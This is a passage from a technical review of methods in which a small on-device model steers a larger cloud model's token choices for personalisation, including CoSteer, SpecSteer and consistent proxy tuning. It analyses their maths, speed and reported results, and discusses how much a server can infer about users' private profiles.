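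In the experiments, mathematics, coding and general-purpose versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote drafts for the 7B mathematics model. The baseline used only the 1.5B mathematics model to write the same total number of candidates. Both approaches were tested on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 100 from MATH-500. Averaged over seven settings from 3 to 192 candidates, both solved 45 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions, while on MATH-500 the single drafter solved 87 percent and the three drafters 86 percent. Computing the extra probabilities added 3 to 10 percent to the time per step.

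The three drafters therefore performed as well as the single one, though only a third of their candidates came from the mathematics model. But that model was well suited to the large model and the reward model, so the experiments don't show how much several drafters would improve on a single drafter that is poorly suited to them.

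## CoSteer: a private profile on the device steers a model in the cloud

The reward-shifted experiments ran all three models on one processor. *CoSteer* divides the work between the cloud and the user's device, where the profile stays. Its developers, at the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, reweight every token, as in proxy-tuning, in four steps:

1. The cloud model reads the query and the reply so far, and returns its logits for the whole vocabulary.
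2. The device runs the small model with and without the profile.
3. The device combines the three distributions and picks the next token.
4. The device sends that token to the cloud, which adds it to the reply.

The server has to return every logit and continue from a partial reply, so CoSteer needs an open-weight model on a server that supports both operations. The two models normally share a vocabulary, but CoSteer also has versions for models that don't.

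### Twenty rounds, one steering strength

CoSteer doesn't use the formula for the target distribution directly. For every token, it starts from P_L and updates the distribution 20 times, using a method from online learning called follow-the-regularised-leader. Let π_t be the distribution after t rounds, with π_0 = P_L, and let R be the probability ratio. After each round, the software gives every token x a score:

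u_t(x) = a · log(π_t(x)/P_L(x)) + b · log R(x).

The paper calls these two weights α and β. Here they are a and b, to avoid confusion with the steering strength. The first term favours tokens that earlier rounds have already raised, and the second favours tokens that suit the profile. The next distribution maximises the total of the scores so far, minus a penalty for moving away from P_L (λ for each round) and another for moving away from the previous round's distribution (1/η). The solution is

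log π_t(x) = [ Σ u_i(x) + tλ log P_L(x) + (1/η) log π_{t−1}(x) ] / (tλ + 1/η) + constant,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to t − 1 and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

This is simpler than it looks. Suppose that every earlier round has only added some multiple of log R to log P_L, so that log π_i = log P_L + c_i log R, plus a constant. This holds at the start, with c_0 = 0. Each score is then (a·c_i + b) log R, again plus a constant. Substituting these scores into the solution gives log P_L a coefficient of exactly one, and gives log R the coefficient

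c_t = [ Σ (a·c_i + b) + c_{t−1}/η ] / (tλ + 1/η).

So π_t is the target distribution with a steering strength of c_t. The 20 rounds only compute this number, which doesn't depend on the token, the profile or the models.

Subtracting the equation for one round from the equation for the next shows how the strength grows:

(tλ + 1/η)(c_t − c_{t−1}) = b + (a − λ)c_{t−1} + (c_{t−1} − c_{t−2})/η.

The default settings are a = 2, b = 1, λ = 2 and η = 10. Because a equals λ, the middle term disappears, and the reward for moving away from P_L cancels the penalty for doing so. Each round then adds about 1/(2t):

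| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 2.58 |

The steering strength never settles at a final value. The team found that scores rose up to about 20 rounds and then levelled off, and chose 20 as the best balance of quality and speed. By this calculation, in choosing the number of rounds they had found a good steering strength, which they could have set directly.

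This matters for LightCoSteer, a faster variant that stops after one round. With the default settings, its strength is only 0.48. In the dinner example, LightCoSteer gives chicken 54 percent, pasta 32 and tofu 14, while CoSteer gives chicken 8 percent, pasta 20 and tofu 72. Since the team always picked the most probable token, LightCoSteer would pick chicken for the vegetarian, and CoSteer would pick tofu. Raising b from 1 to about 3.74 would give LightCoSteer the same output as CoSteer without the 19 extra rounds.

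The ablations, which removed parts of the method, can also be read as tests of different steering strengths. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a reply shares with what the user actually wrote. A 1.5B Qwen2.5 model steered a 7B one. The strengths assume the default settings.

| Version | Strength | Paper abstracts | Product reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0 | 39.8 | 30.2 | 27.6 |
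| LightCoSteer | 0.48 | 41.8 | 31.5 | 27.3 |
| CoSteer with a = 0 | 0.50 | 41.1 | 30.5 | 27.4 |
| CoSteer | 1.78 | 43.0 | 32.7 | 25.9 |

Stronger steering helped with abstracts and reviews but lowered the score for Reddit posts. The two middle rows should be almost identical but differ by up to a point, so some tests may not have used the defaults. In another ablation, the method without the penalty for moving away from P_L scored only slightly below the full method in most cases. Setting λ to zero in the update can't have produced that result, because the strength would reach 10 after one round and 230 after two, so the team must have removed the penalty in some other way.

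### Results on eight datasets

Four of the datasets test personalised writing. The Cogenesis task is to write everyday texts, such as emails and invitations, based on an invented person's profile and past writing. GPT-4o scores the results from 1 to 10. The other three datasets, from the LongLaMP collection, test the writing of the abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts in the table above, with the user's earlier writing as the profile.

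The other four (HelpSteer, TruthfulQA, UltraChat and Personal Preference Eval) supply ordinary questions, 200 from each. For these, the "profile" is just a stated preference for a creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answer, and a reward model scores how well the answer fits it. The table shows average scores for "creative" with each of the five model pairs.

| Large model | Small model | Large alone | Steered | Large, given the preference | Small, given the preference | Gap closed |
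|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.888 | 0.621 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.702 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.888 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.704 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.798 | 102% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.890 | 0.639 | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.910 | 0.639 | 0% |

In the second row, the 7B model scored higher alone than the 32B model it steered. A user who can run a 7B model would have got more creative answers by keeping the whole task on the device, without sending any data to the cloud. The 7B model alone was also better for concise answers, while steering was better for verbose and uplifting ones. Averaged over the four preferences, the 7B model scored 0.827 alone and the steered model 0.824. Steering had a small advantage in personalised writing on Cogenesis, where the steered model scored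 8.64 for personalisation and the 7B model alone scored 8.60.

How much steering helps also depends on the preference. With the 32B and 7B pair, steering closed 126 percent of the gap for verbose answers but only 7 percent for concise ones. With the Llama pair, it closed 92 percent of the gap for concise answers, so the method can produce short replies with some models.

The 0.6B model had almost no effect on any of the four preferences. CoSteer suggests that its penalty terms hold back the steering when the small model is much weaker than the large one. The derivation above contradicts this, because the strength is 1.78 for any pair of models. For concise answers, a weak signal is a better explanation, since the instruction raised the 0.6B model's own score only from 0.598 to 0.600. But asking for creativity raised its score by 0.07, nearly as much as it raised the score of the 1.5B model,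 which did steer its partner. The large Qwen3 models may have given their top tokens too much probability for the ratio to change the order.

The same 0.6B model did better with full profiles. On Cogenesis it closed 68 percent of the personalisation gap with the 8B model and 42 percent with the 32B model. A long profile may change the small model's probabilities more than a one-line instruction does. The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern, and its overall quality score on Cogenesis fell from 7.69 to 7.29. The team attribute this to the 1B model's tendency to write short responses.

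The paper also compares CoSteer with proxy-tuning on LongLaMP, using small models tuned on 1,000 examples from each dataset. CoSteer scored higher on most measures, but the tuned models had learned the task rather than the habits of a particular user. Applying the probability ratio to the 1.5B model itself, with no cloud model, scored higher than CoSteer on two of the three measures for abstracts but did much worse on reviews.

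### Irrelevant profiles and slow connections

A device may retrieve the wrong part of a user's history. To simulate this, the team gave the 1.5B model product reviews as the profile when the task was to write an abstract, and made similar mismatches for the other tasks. Steered abstracts and reviews scored about the same as the unsteered 7B model's, but Reddit posts got worse, with ROUGE-1 falling from 27.6 to 24.7. The team stress that CoSteer still beat the small model in this test, but a user could have avoided the drop on Reddit posts by switching steering off. In a less extreme test, a simple keyword search chose the history, and the scores changed by less than a point.

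Every token requires a network exchange because the cloud model can't continue until it knows which token the device has chosen. The CoSteer paper estimates about 40 milliseconds for the exchange, 40 for the cloud model and 25 for the 20 rounds of updating. The small model adds no delay because it runs while the device waits for the cloud. In each exchange, the server sends a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so at two bytes per logit, that comes to roughly 300 kilobytes for each token of the reply, or 75 megabytes for a 250-token reply.

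A variant called AdaCoSteer reduces the number of exchanges by letting the cloud model finish the reply alone once it has been confident for several tokens in a row. It runs nearly as fast as the cloud model without steering, but it kept only about a third of CoSteer's gain on abstracts and none on reviews. As with Nudging, the large model's confidence does not reliably show that the user's preference no longer matters. SpecSteer instead reduces the number of exchanges by sending several draft tokens at once.

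### What the server can infer from the reply

The CoSteer paper says its system enforces a strict privacy boundary because the server never receives the profile or the small model's probabilities. But the server does receive every token of the reply, and the paper doesn't test what those tokens reveal.

One of the Cogenesis profiles describes a 57-year-old estate agent who volunteers for a housing charity, plays golf every Wednesday and is secretly learning Spanish. The task is to write an invitation to a charity event that draws on his volunteering and "personal charm". GPT-4o gives higher scores to texts that fit the profile, so a high-scoring invitation is likely to contain private details. The server receives these details as the device chooses each word.

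Less obvious word choices also reveal information about the user. Suppose one user in ten is vegetarian, and the device samples from the target distribution for vegetarians and from P_L for everyone else. In the dinner example, the full version of CoSteer writes "tofu" for 72 percent of vegetarians and 5 percent of other users. Seeing that word raises the probability that the user is vegetarian from 10 to 61 percent. With LightCoSteer's strength of 0.48, the probability would rise only to 24 percent. Stronger steering therefore makes the reply more personal but also reveals more about the user.

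The server can do this calculation for many possible facts. It knows P_L, and if the device uses a public small model, the server can run the same model with guessed profiles and see which guess best explains the tokens it received. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this attack, in which the attacker collects a model's replies with and without a given fact in its prompt, then learns to tell them apart. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to detect 15 kinds of personal fact, such as health conditions, from Claude Opus 4.6's replies to routine requests. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 32 percentage points. The difference was 6 points for a language model that only read the replies looking for disclosures. In these tests the facts were in Claude's own prompt and nobody was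 steering it, so the figures don't carry over directly to CoSteer.

Two studies measured leakage from systems that split the work between a device and the cloud. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), Salemi and Zamani present P³, in which the cloud model drafts ten tokens at a time and a small model with the user's profile replaces the first token to which it assigns too low a probability. They asked a strong language model to pick the user's profile from five similar ones. It was right 24 percent of the time given the query and the personalised reply, and 22.5 percent given the query alone, where chance is 20 percent. When it guessed an attribute such as religion or occupation, the reply raised its accuracy from 55 to 58.5 percent.

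These increases are small, only three and seven more correct guesses in tests of 200 examples each. But the attack was also weak, because the attacker read the finished reply without being told which tokens the device had replaced. The server would know which tokens these were, and the profile most directly affected them. They made up about 9 percent of the total.

In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much more leakage. They gave a 1.5B model on the device a private passage needed to answer a medical question, and gave a 72B cloud model only the question and the possible answers. As in CoSteer, the device combined the two models' probabilities and returned only the chosen token, but it used a weighted average instead of a ratio. Over the whole reply, the cloud model's lists of its 100 most probable tokens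 at each step together included 43.0 percent of the tokens in the crucial parts of the passage. From these lists, the cloud model reconstructed 39.2 percent of the words in the passage.

Some of those words would have appeared anyway, because 100 tokens per step cover much ordinary medical vocabulary. The main results don't include a comparison with replies written without the passage, but another test suggests that this overlap is large. When the team made the device avoid revealing tokens so strictly that accuracy fell to 20 percent, worse than guessing among four answers, the lists still contained 25.6 percent of the private tokens.

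### Defences

*CoSteer* suggests filtering out personal identifiers before sending a token. P³ does this by replacing items such as phone numbers and email addresses with a placeholder. But most of what a profile reveals isn't an identifier. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants with access to private records answer routine messages, then asked another model to guess sensitive facts about the user from the replies. Three leading models almost never named the sensitive fact when told not to overshare. Even so, the other model could guess it within three tries from at least one of five replies for 16 to 25 percent of the combinations of user, fact and task, after subtracting the rate for users without the fact. The clues included a request for an unsweetened drink and a need to be back before sundown on Friday.

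Huang and colleagues suggest having a separate model rewrite replies before they are sent. In CoSteer this would be too late, because each token goes to the server as soon as the device chooses it. Removing sensitive details from the profile beforehand would work, but it would make the replies less personalised. In experiments with users' tweets, *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) found that the same features that make a text sound like its author can also identify the author.

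Zhang and colleagues propose another option, a defence called CoVEIL that changes how the device picks tokens. It penalises a token if the small model, having read the private text, gives it a higher probability than the cloud model does. In systems where the device uploads its probabilities, CoVEIL cut the exposure of private tokens by 76 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. When the device sends only the chosen token, as in CoSteer, CoVEIL reduced exposure only from 43.0 to 40.4 percent, and accuracy fell from 59 to 56 percent. Reducing exposure to 33 percent lowered accuracy to 41 percent, below the 44.5 percent that the better of the two models scored alone. Even if the device withholds its probabilities, it must still send a token, and the tokens that CoVEIL penalises are often the ones that make the answer correct.

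*InvisibleInk* (2025) offers a formal privacy guarantee by limiting how much private text can change each logit. CoSteer could do something similar by keeping every log ratio between −C and C and sampling tokens at random. At a steering strength of β, the profile could then make a token at most e^(2βC) times as probable. These factors multiply over a reply. With β = 1 and C = 0.01, the profile could change a token's probability by only about 2 percent, which is too little to personalise anything. Yet over 250 tokens the bound is e^5, so the profile could still make the whole reply about 148 times as probable. Real replies would usually reveal much less than this worst case, but a useful amount of steering would make the guarantee almost meaningless.

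One clear benefit of keeping the profile on the device is that the server learns only from requests the user chooses to make. Salemi and Zamani point out that a provider who receives a profile, even in disguised form, can keep querying it without the user's involvement. But even with CoSteer, many requests together can reveal more than any single one. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, recovered information from hidden profiles by comparing an assistant's choices across several ordinary tasks, such as recommending a restaurant and then arranging catering. A cloud provider may see years of such choices from the same account.

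## SpecSteer: the device drafts and the cloud checks

SpecSteer (March 2026), which shares some authors with CoSteer, doesn't need a network exchange for every token. The small model on the device drafts several tokens with the user's profile in its prompt, and the cloud checks them all at once. The check is a version of the one in reward-shifted sampling. P+ cancels out of the check, so the server doesn't need the profile.

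Lv and colleagues first tested whether the device needs the cloud. They gave 0.6B and 1.5B Qwen models the user's past writing, tuned them on it, or did both. They compared these models with 32B models that had no access to the user's data. Across six writing tasks, the 32B models did better on 22 of 24 scores.

### Drafting, checking and replacing

SpecSteer works as follows:

1. The informed small model writes K draft tokens, and the device sends them to the server.
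2. The server runs the large model and its own copy of the plain small model over the draft in parallel.
3. Going from left to right, the server accepts each draft token x with probability min(1, P_L(x)/(λP-(x))), where λ is a constant set in advance.
4. If every token passes, the server sends a short confirmation and the device starts the next draft.
5. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft. It subtracts β times the plain small model's logits from the large model's, and sends the device the 32 highest results.
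6. The device adds β times the informed small model's logits for those 32 tokens, applies softmax and samples a replacement.

Without the limit of 32 tokens, the replacement would come from the target distribution, but the output as a whole still wouldn't follow that distribution exactly, for two reasons. SpecSteer uses the constant λ in place of the normaliser Z, which varies by position and depends on P+. It also draws replacements from the whole target distribution, whereas the exact method draws them only from tokens that the accepted drafts supply too rarely.

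The dinner example shows the effect of λ, with β = 1 and no limit on the list:

| λ | Drafts accepted | Chicken | Pasta | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 63% | 0.318 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.295 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| 0.733 (the true Z) | 84% | 0.251 | 0.354 | 0.395 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

At λ = 1, the output is close to the target of 0.318, 0.341 and 0.341. Setting λ to the true Z moves the output further from the target, because that value is correct only with the exact replacement rule. At λ = 0.5, every draft passes and the output equals P+, so the large model has no effect.

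The first row matches the target because 1.17 is the highest P_L/P- of any token (0.70/0.60 for chicken). When λ is at least that high, every token passes with probability P_L/(λP-), which never exceeds 1 and so is never capped. Both the accepted tokens and the replacements then follow the target distribution. Over a full vocabulary, however, the highest P_L/P- could be enormous, and with a λ that high, almost every draft would fail.

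λ therefore determines how much of the text the small model generates. The small model generates nearly everything when λ is very low. When λ is very high, almost every token comes from the target distribution, as in proxy-tuning, but each token again requires its own network exchange.

### What the server has to provide

SpecSteer requires more from the provider than CoSteer does. The server has to score text it didn't generate, run a second model, and return a mixture of the two models' logits after each rejection.

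The device, instead of the provider, could run the plain small model and send P-(x) along with each draft token. This wouldn't reveal anything the server couldn't work out, because the plain model reads only the query and the reply so far, which the server already has. The device would do more work, but the user could switch to a different small model without the provider's help.

The list of 32 tokens is a more serious problem. At β = 1, the server ranks tokens by P_L/P-, so a very improbable token can rank high. A token with a probability of one in a million under the large model and one in 100 million under the plain small model has a ratio of 100, far above chicken (1.17), pasta (0.83) and tofu (0.5). A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could easily contain 32 such tokens, and the device would then have to pick a replacement from a list with no sensible words. Ranking by P_L would avoid this.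 Lv and colleagues don't report a test of the shortened list, and their main algorithm uses the full set of logits, so their results may not reflect the problem.

*AsymSpec* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a device can check, in ordinary speculative sampling, whether the server has sent a long enough list of its most probable tokens. The device calculates the largest error that the missing tokens could cause. If it is too large, the server sends more tokens or switches to an exact method. When a 4B Qwen3 model drafted for a 32B one, a list of 16 tokens gave an average error of about 1 percent, measured as total variation distance.

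Steering needs a stricter check, because a missing token can have a high probability ratio. Suppose that the server sends its most probable tokens and that S is the sum of P_L·R^β over this list. Let δ be the large model's total probability for all other tokens, and M the highest value of R^β among them. The error is then at most

δM / (S + δM).

For the five dinner words in the section on GPT-3.5, δ is 0.05, M is 5 and S is 0.49, so the error could reach 34 percent. The device would need both small models' probabilities to find M, which is another reason to run the plain model locally.

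### Results for four pairs of models

Lv and colleagues tested SpecSteer on the three LongLaMP tasks that CoSteer used. Only the small model received the user's past writing. The table shows ROUGE-1 (word-overlap) scores at λ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Small and large model | Task | Small model with profile | Large model | SpecSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | Abstracts | 39.89 | 40.18 | 41.35 |
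| | Reviews | 23.18 | 31.18 | 33.03 |
| | Reddit posts | 25.50 | 29.46 | 30.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B | Abstracts | 36.81 | 38.50 | 39.73 |
| | Reviews | 26.39 | 31.73 | 32.70 |
| | Reddit posts | 24.53 | 29.14 | 30.22 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | Abstracts | 41.38 | 40.18 | 43.91 |
| | Reviews | 32.77 | 31.18 | 34.81 |
| | Reddit posts | 29.02 | 29.46 | 29.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | Abstracts | 37.89 | 39.04 | 39.54 |
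| | Reviews | 30.53 | 31.71 | 31.88 |
| | Reddit posts | 23.14 | 27.84 | 24.29 |

SpecSteer beat both of its models in ten of the twelve comparisons, usually by 1 to 2.5 points. The most striking result was on reviews with the smallest Qwen3 model, which scored 8 points below the large model by itself but almost 2 points above it when the two were combined. SpecSteer also helped when the profile was poor. When Lv and colleagues added irrelevant text to this small model's prompt, it scored 23.5 on reviews by itself and 31.8 with SpecSteer, still slightly above the large model.

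The Llama pair did much worse on Reddit posts, scoring 3.6 points below the large model alone, and gained at most half a point on the other two tasks. The 8B Qwen3 model on its own beat the 32B model on abstracts and reviews, so a user whose device can run it has less reason to accept the extra complexity of combining it with a cloud model.

Lv and colleagues didn't measure how well the large model performs when given the profile directly, so these results don't show how close SpecSteer comes to that performance, and the gap closed can't be calculated. Giving the large model the profile is the obvious alternative for a user who doesn't mind sharing the data.

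The SpecSteer paper estimates that, with 10,000 tokens of private context, the method needs about 3.5 times less computation than a large model that reads the context itself. Some saving is plausible, because only the small model has to process the context. But the paper also estimates a 43 percent saving with just 100 tokens of context, which is hard to explain. The large model has to process every draft token, including those the server rejects. For this reason, *Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) calculates that drafting normally increases the total computation per token of output. SpecSteer's estimate therefore probably leaves out some of the large model's work.

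### When tuning damages the small model

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues tuned the small model on users' past writing with LoRA instead of putting that writing in its prompt. Tuning made the 0.6B Qwen3 model worse on all three tasks. SpecSteer more than made up the loss on reviews, but recovered only part of it on abstracts and Reddit posts:

| Task | Small model before tuning | Small model after tuning | SpecSteer with the tuned model | Large model alone |
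|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 36.58 | 33.01 | 34.25 | 40.18 |
| Reviews | 24.15 | 22.22 | 26.28 | 31.18 |
| Reddit posts | 26.32 | 14.20 | 16.75 | 29.46 |

Lv and colleagues emphasise that the combination beat the tuned small model on Reddit posts, but it scored nearly 13 points below the large model alone, so the user would have been much better off without steering.

A gap in the acceptance test may explain this. Because P+ cancels out, the server checks only whether the large model gives each token a much lower probability than the plain small model does, not whether tuning has distorted the small model's choices. For example, if the tuned model starts repeating a phrase, both of the server's models may assign a high probability to further repetition, and the drafts will pass. After a rejection, the damaged model's probabilities also affect the choice of replacement. A safer system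 could compare a few steered and unsteered replies on the device and turn steering off when the steered ones are worse.

Tuning improved the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. With the tuned model, SpecSteer beat the large model on abstracts and reviews but still scored a point lower on Reddit posts.

### Speed, λ and β

Lv and colleagues measured the effect of λ with the 0.6B and 32B Qwen3 models. In the table, acceptance is averaged over the three tasks, and the speed-up is relative to the large model alone. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

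| λ | Drafts accepted | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Speed-up | Break-even network delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 40% | 41.85 | 33.68 | 30.45 | 1.12 | 8 ms |
| 0.5 | 56% | 41.35 | 33.03 | 30.79 | 1.74 | 40 ms |
| 0.1 | 80% | 41.16 | 32.38 | 29.85 | 2.36 | 87 ms |
| 0.01 | 82% | 40.85 | 32.00 | 29.17 | 2.43 | 92 ms |

Lv and colleagues highlight a speed-up of 2.36, which they got with λ = 0.1. Their main quality results use λ = 0.5, which gave a speed-up of 1.74. The faster setting lowered quality by less than a point on each task.

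In the dinner example, the large model already has no effect at λ = 0.5. In the experiment, it still had a clear effect at 0.1, where reviews scored 32.4 compared with 23.2 for the small model alone. Real drafts include tokens to which the large model gives a far lower probability than it gives "tofu". Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 hardly raised the acceptance rate, so the large model gave most of the tokens still rejected less than a hundredth of the probability that the plain small model gave them. Replacing these tokens seems to account for much of the improvement, just as Nudging improved answers by replacing about a tenth of the tokens.

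SpecSteer was also much faster than *CoSteer*. At λ = 0.5, it generated 39.3 tokens per second, while CoSteer generated 9.7 and the large model alone 22.6. Quality was similar: CoSteer scored slightly higher on abstracts and Reddit posts, and SpecSteer on reviews. LightCoSteer generated 16.0 tokens per second and is a fairer comparison, because it avoids CoSteer's unnecessary extra rounds of updating. Ordinary speculative sampling was no faster than the large model alone, because only 29 to 40 percent of the personalised drafts passed its test.

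Lv and colleagues also varied β from 0.5 to 2.5. The scores showed no clear trend up to 2.0, then fell at 2.5 to below those of the large model alone on all three tasks. However, on each of the six measures reported, the scores for the first four settings all end in the same digit. For abstracts, ROUGE-1 was 41.55, 41.35, 40.15 and 41.95. Separate measurements would almost never match like this, and Lv and colleagues give no explanation. Until someone repeats the test, these scores are weak evidence that the exact value of β matters little.

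Lv and colleagues also leave it unclear which procedure produced their results. They report using greedy decoding in every experiment, but SpecSteer accepts drafts at random and samples its replacements, and they don't explain how they combined the two. The acceptance rule assumes that the device samples its drafts from P+. With greedy drafting and λ = 0.5, the reply in the dinner example would always be "tofu", whereas sampling would produce it half the time.

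### Adding a real network

The reported speeds don't seem to include network delay. LightCoSteer took 62 milliseconds per token, only 18 more than the large model alone, but CoSteer had estimated 40 milliseconds for each network exchange.

The table's last column shows the estimated longest round trip (the time for a message to reach the server and the reply to come back) at which SpecSteer would still match the speed of the large model alone. The estimate assumes five tokens per draft, since Lv and colleagues don't give their number, and the same chance of acceptance at every position. If that chance is a, each exchange yields 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens on average. At λ = 0.1, this is 3.4 tokens. SpecSteer saves 25.5 milliseconds per token, so a round trip of about 87 milliseconds would cancel the saving. At λ = 1, where the output is closest to the target distribution, the saving disappears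 with a round trip of only 8 milliseconds.

Other research on drafting between a device and the cloud gives similar limits on network delay. Lyu and colleagues calculate a break-even delay of 47 milliseconds if the large model takes 50 milliseconds per token and 70 percent of drafts pass. If 85 percent pass, the limit is 108 milliseconds. When the large model takes 20 milliseconds per token, the limit at 85 percent falls to 13 milliseconds, and at 70 percent drafting on the device is slower even with no delay. Faster servers therefore make the method less useful. *DSD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which running everything in the cloud became faster once the round trip exceeded 50 to 60 milliseconds. A connection to a nearby data centre may take 10 to 30 milliseconds, but mobile and long-distance connections often take longer.

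*SpecRelay* (2026) measured speed under artificial delays, using a desktop graphics card as the user's device. A 1.7B model wrote drafts for a 14B one, with no personalisation. When the device waited for each reply before continuing, speed on a mixed set of questions fell from 51.9 tokens per second with no added delay to 29.9 at 100 milliseconds and 12.5 at 500. Letting the device send further drafts before the reply arrived raised the speed at 500 milliseconds to about 18. If a token was rejected, the server discarded any drafts that followed it without running the large model on them.

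SpecSteer could use the same technique, but many of the extra drafts would be wasted. If the cloud accepts each token 80 percent of the time, about a third of five-token drafts pass in full, and any rejection invalidates what the device has written since. Yang and colleagues avoid this waste by having the device work on another request while it waits. This works better for an office gateway that serves many people than for a phone with one user.

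Lyu and colleagues also point out that putting both models on the server is usually faster than splitting them. A user who wants to keep a profile private can't put the informed small model there. The split may still benefit the provider, because a busy server can support more users if it doesn't write the drafts. If each draft has five tokens that take 10 milliseconds each to write, and checking the draft takes 50 milliseconds, the server could support up to twice as many users.

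### Rejected drafts also reach the server

SpecSteer sends the server all the drafts that the small model writes using the profile, including those the server rejects, whereas with CoSteer the server receives only the tokens that end up in the reply. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rejected drafts leak private information in ordinary speculative sampling by hiding a six-digit code in a private document. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the server received all six digits in rejected drafts. The paper didn't test SpecSteer, which accepts more private drafts but sends them to the server in the same way.

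In their alternative, ADLER, the cloud drafts instead of the device. It sends the device its draft with the probabilities of the top 64 tokens at each position. The device reweights these probabilities privately and chooses each token. When its choice differs from the cloud's, it sends back the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there. The cloud never receives a word that isn't in the final answer.

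Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on arithmetic problems, with the numbers hidden from the cloud. With no limit on what the answer could reveal, ADLER raised the accuracy of a 0.5B model on the device from 41 to 83 percent, compared with 92 percent when the cloud received the full problem. They estimate that communication would take 5.4 seconds per answer with ADLER and 29.6 seconds if the device and cloud had an exchange at every token. ADLER requires top-token probabilities, a way to continue from a partial answer, and a server that stores its earlier computations. Software for running open-weight models offers all three, so the provider wouldn't need to host a small model or add a special draft-checking service.

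## When the small and large models do not match

Steering takes a change learned by a small model and applies it to a larger one. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) found that when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs significantly, proxy-tuning can do worse than either the large model or the tuned small model alone.

### How two good models can give a bad answer

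Suppose a question has two possible answers. The plain small model gives the right one a probability of 0.90, but it is overconfident on questions like this, so tuning lowers the figure to 0.60. The large model was never overconfident and gives the right answer 0.60 from the start. With β = 1, steering produces the following:

| Answer | P_L | P- | P+ | Ratio P+/P- | P_L × ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
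| Right | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The large model and the tuned small model both give the right answer the higher probability, but the steered model makes the wrong answer four times as likely as the right one. This happens because the ratio corrects a fault that the large model doesn't have. If the large model had also started at 0.90, the same ratio would have lowered it to 0.60, as intended.

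### Training the small model inside the sum

Consistent proxy tuning, introduced earlier, prevents this kind of mistake by fitting the whole sum of logits to the training answers instead of tuning the small model alone. For each answer y, He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, minimise

−log softmax( s₊ + α(s_L − s₋) )[y].

Only the informed small model changes during training. Setting α to 1 gives the proxy-tuning formula, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary tuning.

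In the example, consistent training would leave the small model at 0.90, because the large model's 0.60 needs no correction. More generally, if the training data support a distribution q, the ideal P+ at α = 1 is proportional to q · P-/P_L. A small model trained this way may do badly on its own. It is also fitted to one large model, so the user may have to retrain it when the provider retires that model.

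He and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to steer the 13B model on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and classification. Ordinary proxy-tuning averaged 70.6 percent, the same as the tuned 7B model alone. Consistent training raised the average to 73.0 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for a 13B model tuned directly. Accuracy was usually highest when α was about the same in training and in use, which supports the reasoning behind the method. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 32 percent when α was 0.2 in training and 2.0 in use, and 58 percent when it was 2.0 in both.

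Xie and colleagues later compared the two methods in four model families, using eleven tests of classification, question answering and inference. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Small and large model | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Proxy-tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
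| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

Ordinary proxy-tuning scored below the tuned small model in every family. With Qwen3, it also scored below the untuned large model, so steering can lower the large model's score even when both models come from the same family. On one test of cause and effect, the untuned 14B model scored 96.4 percent and the tuned 8B model 97.4 percent, but the steered model scored 86.2 percent.

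Consistent training made up the loss in three of the four families, although it beat the tuned small model by only 1 to 2 points. The exception was the Mistral pair, whose two models are the same size, so the "large" one had less to add.

He et al. note that the user can store the large model's logits for the training examples, because the large model doesn't change during training. Estimating most of these logits, as Xie et al. do, gave averages within half a point of those from consistent training in all four families.

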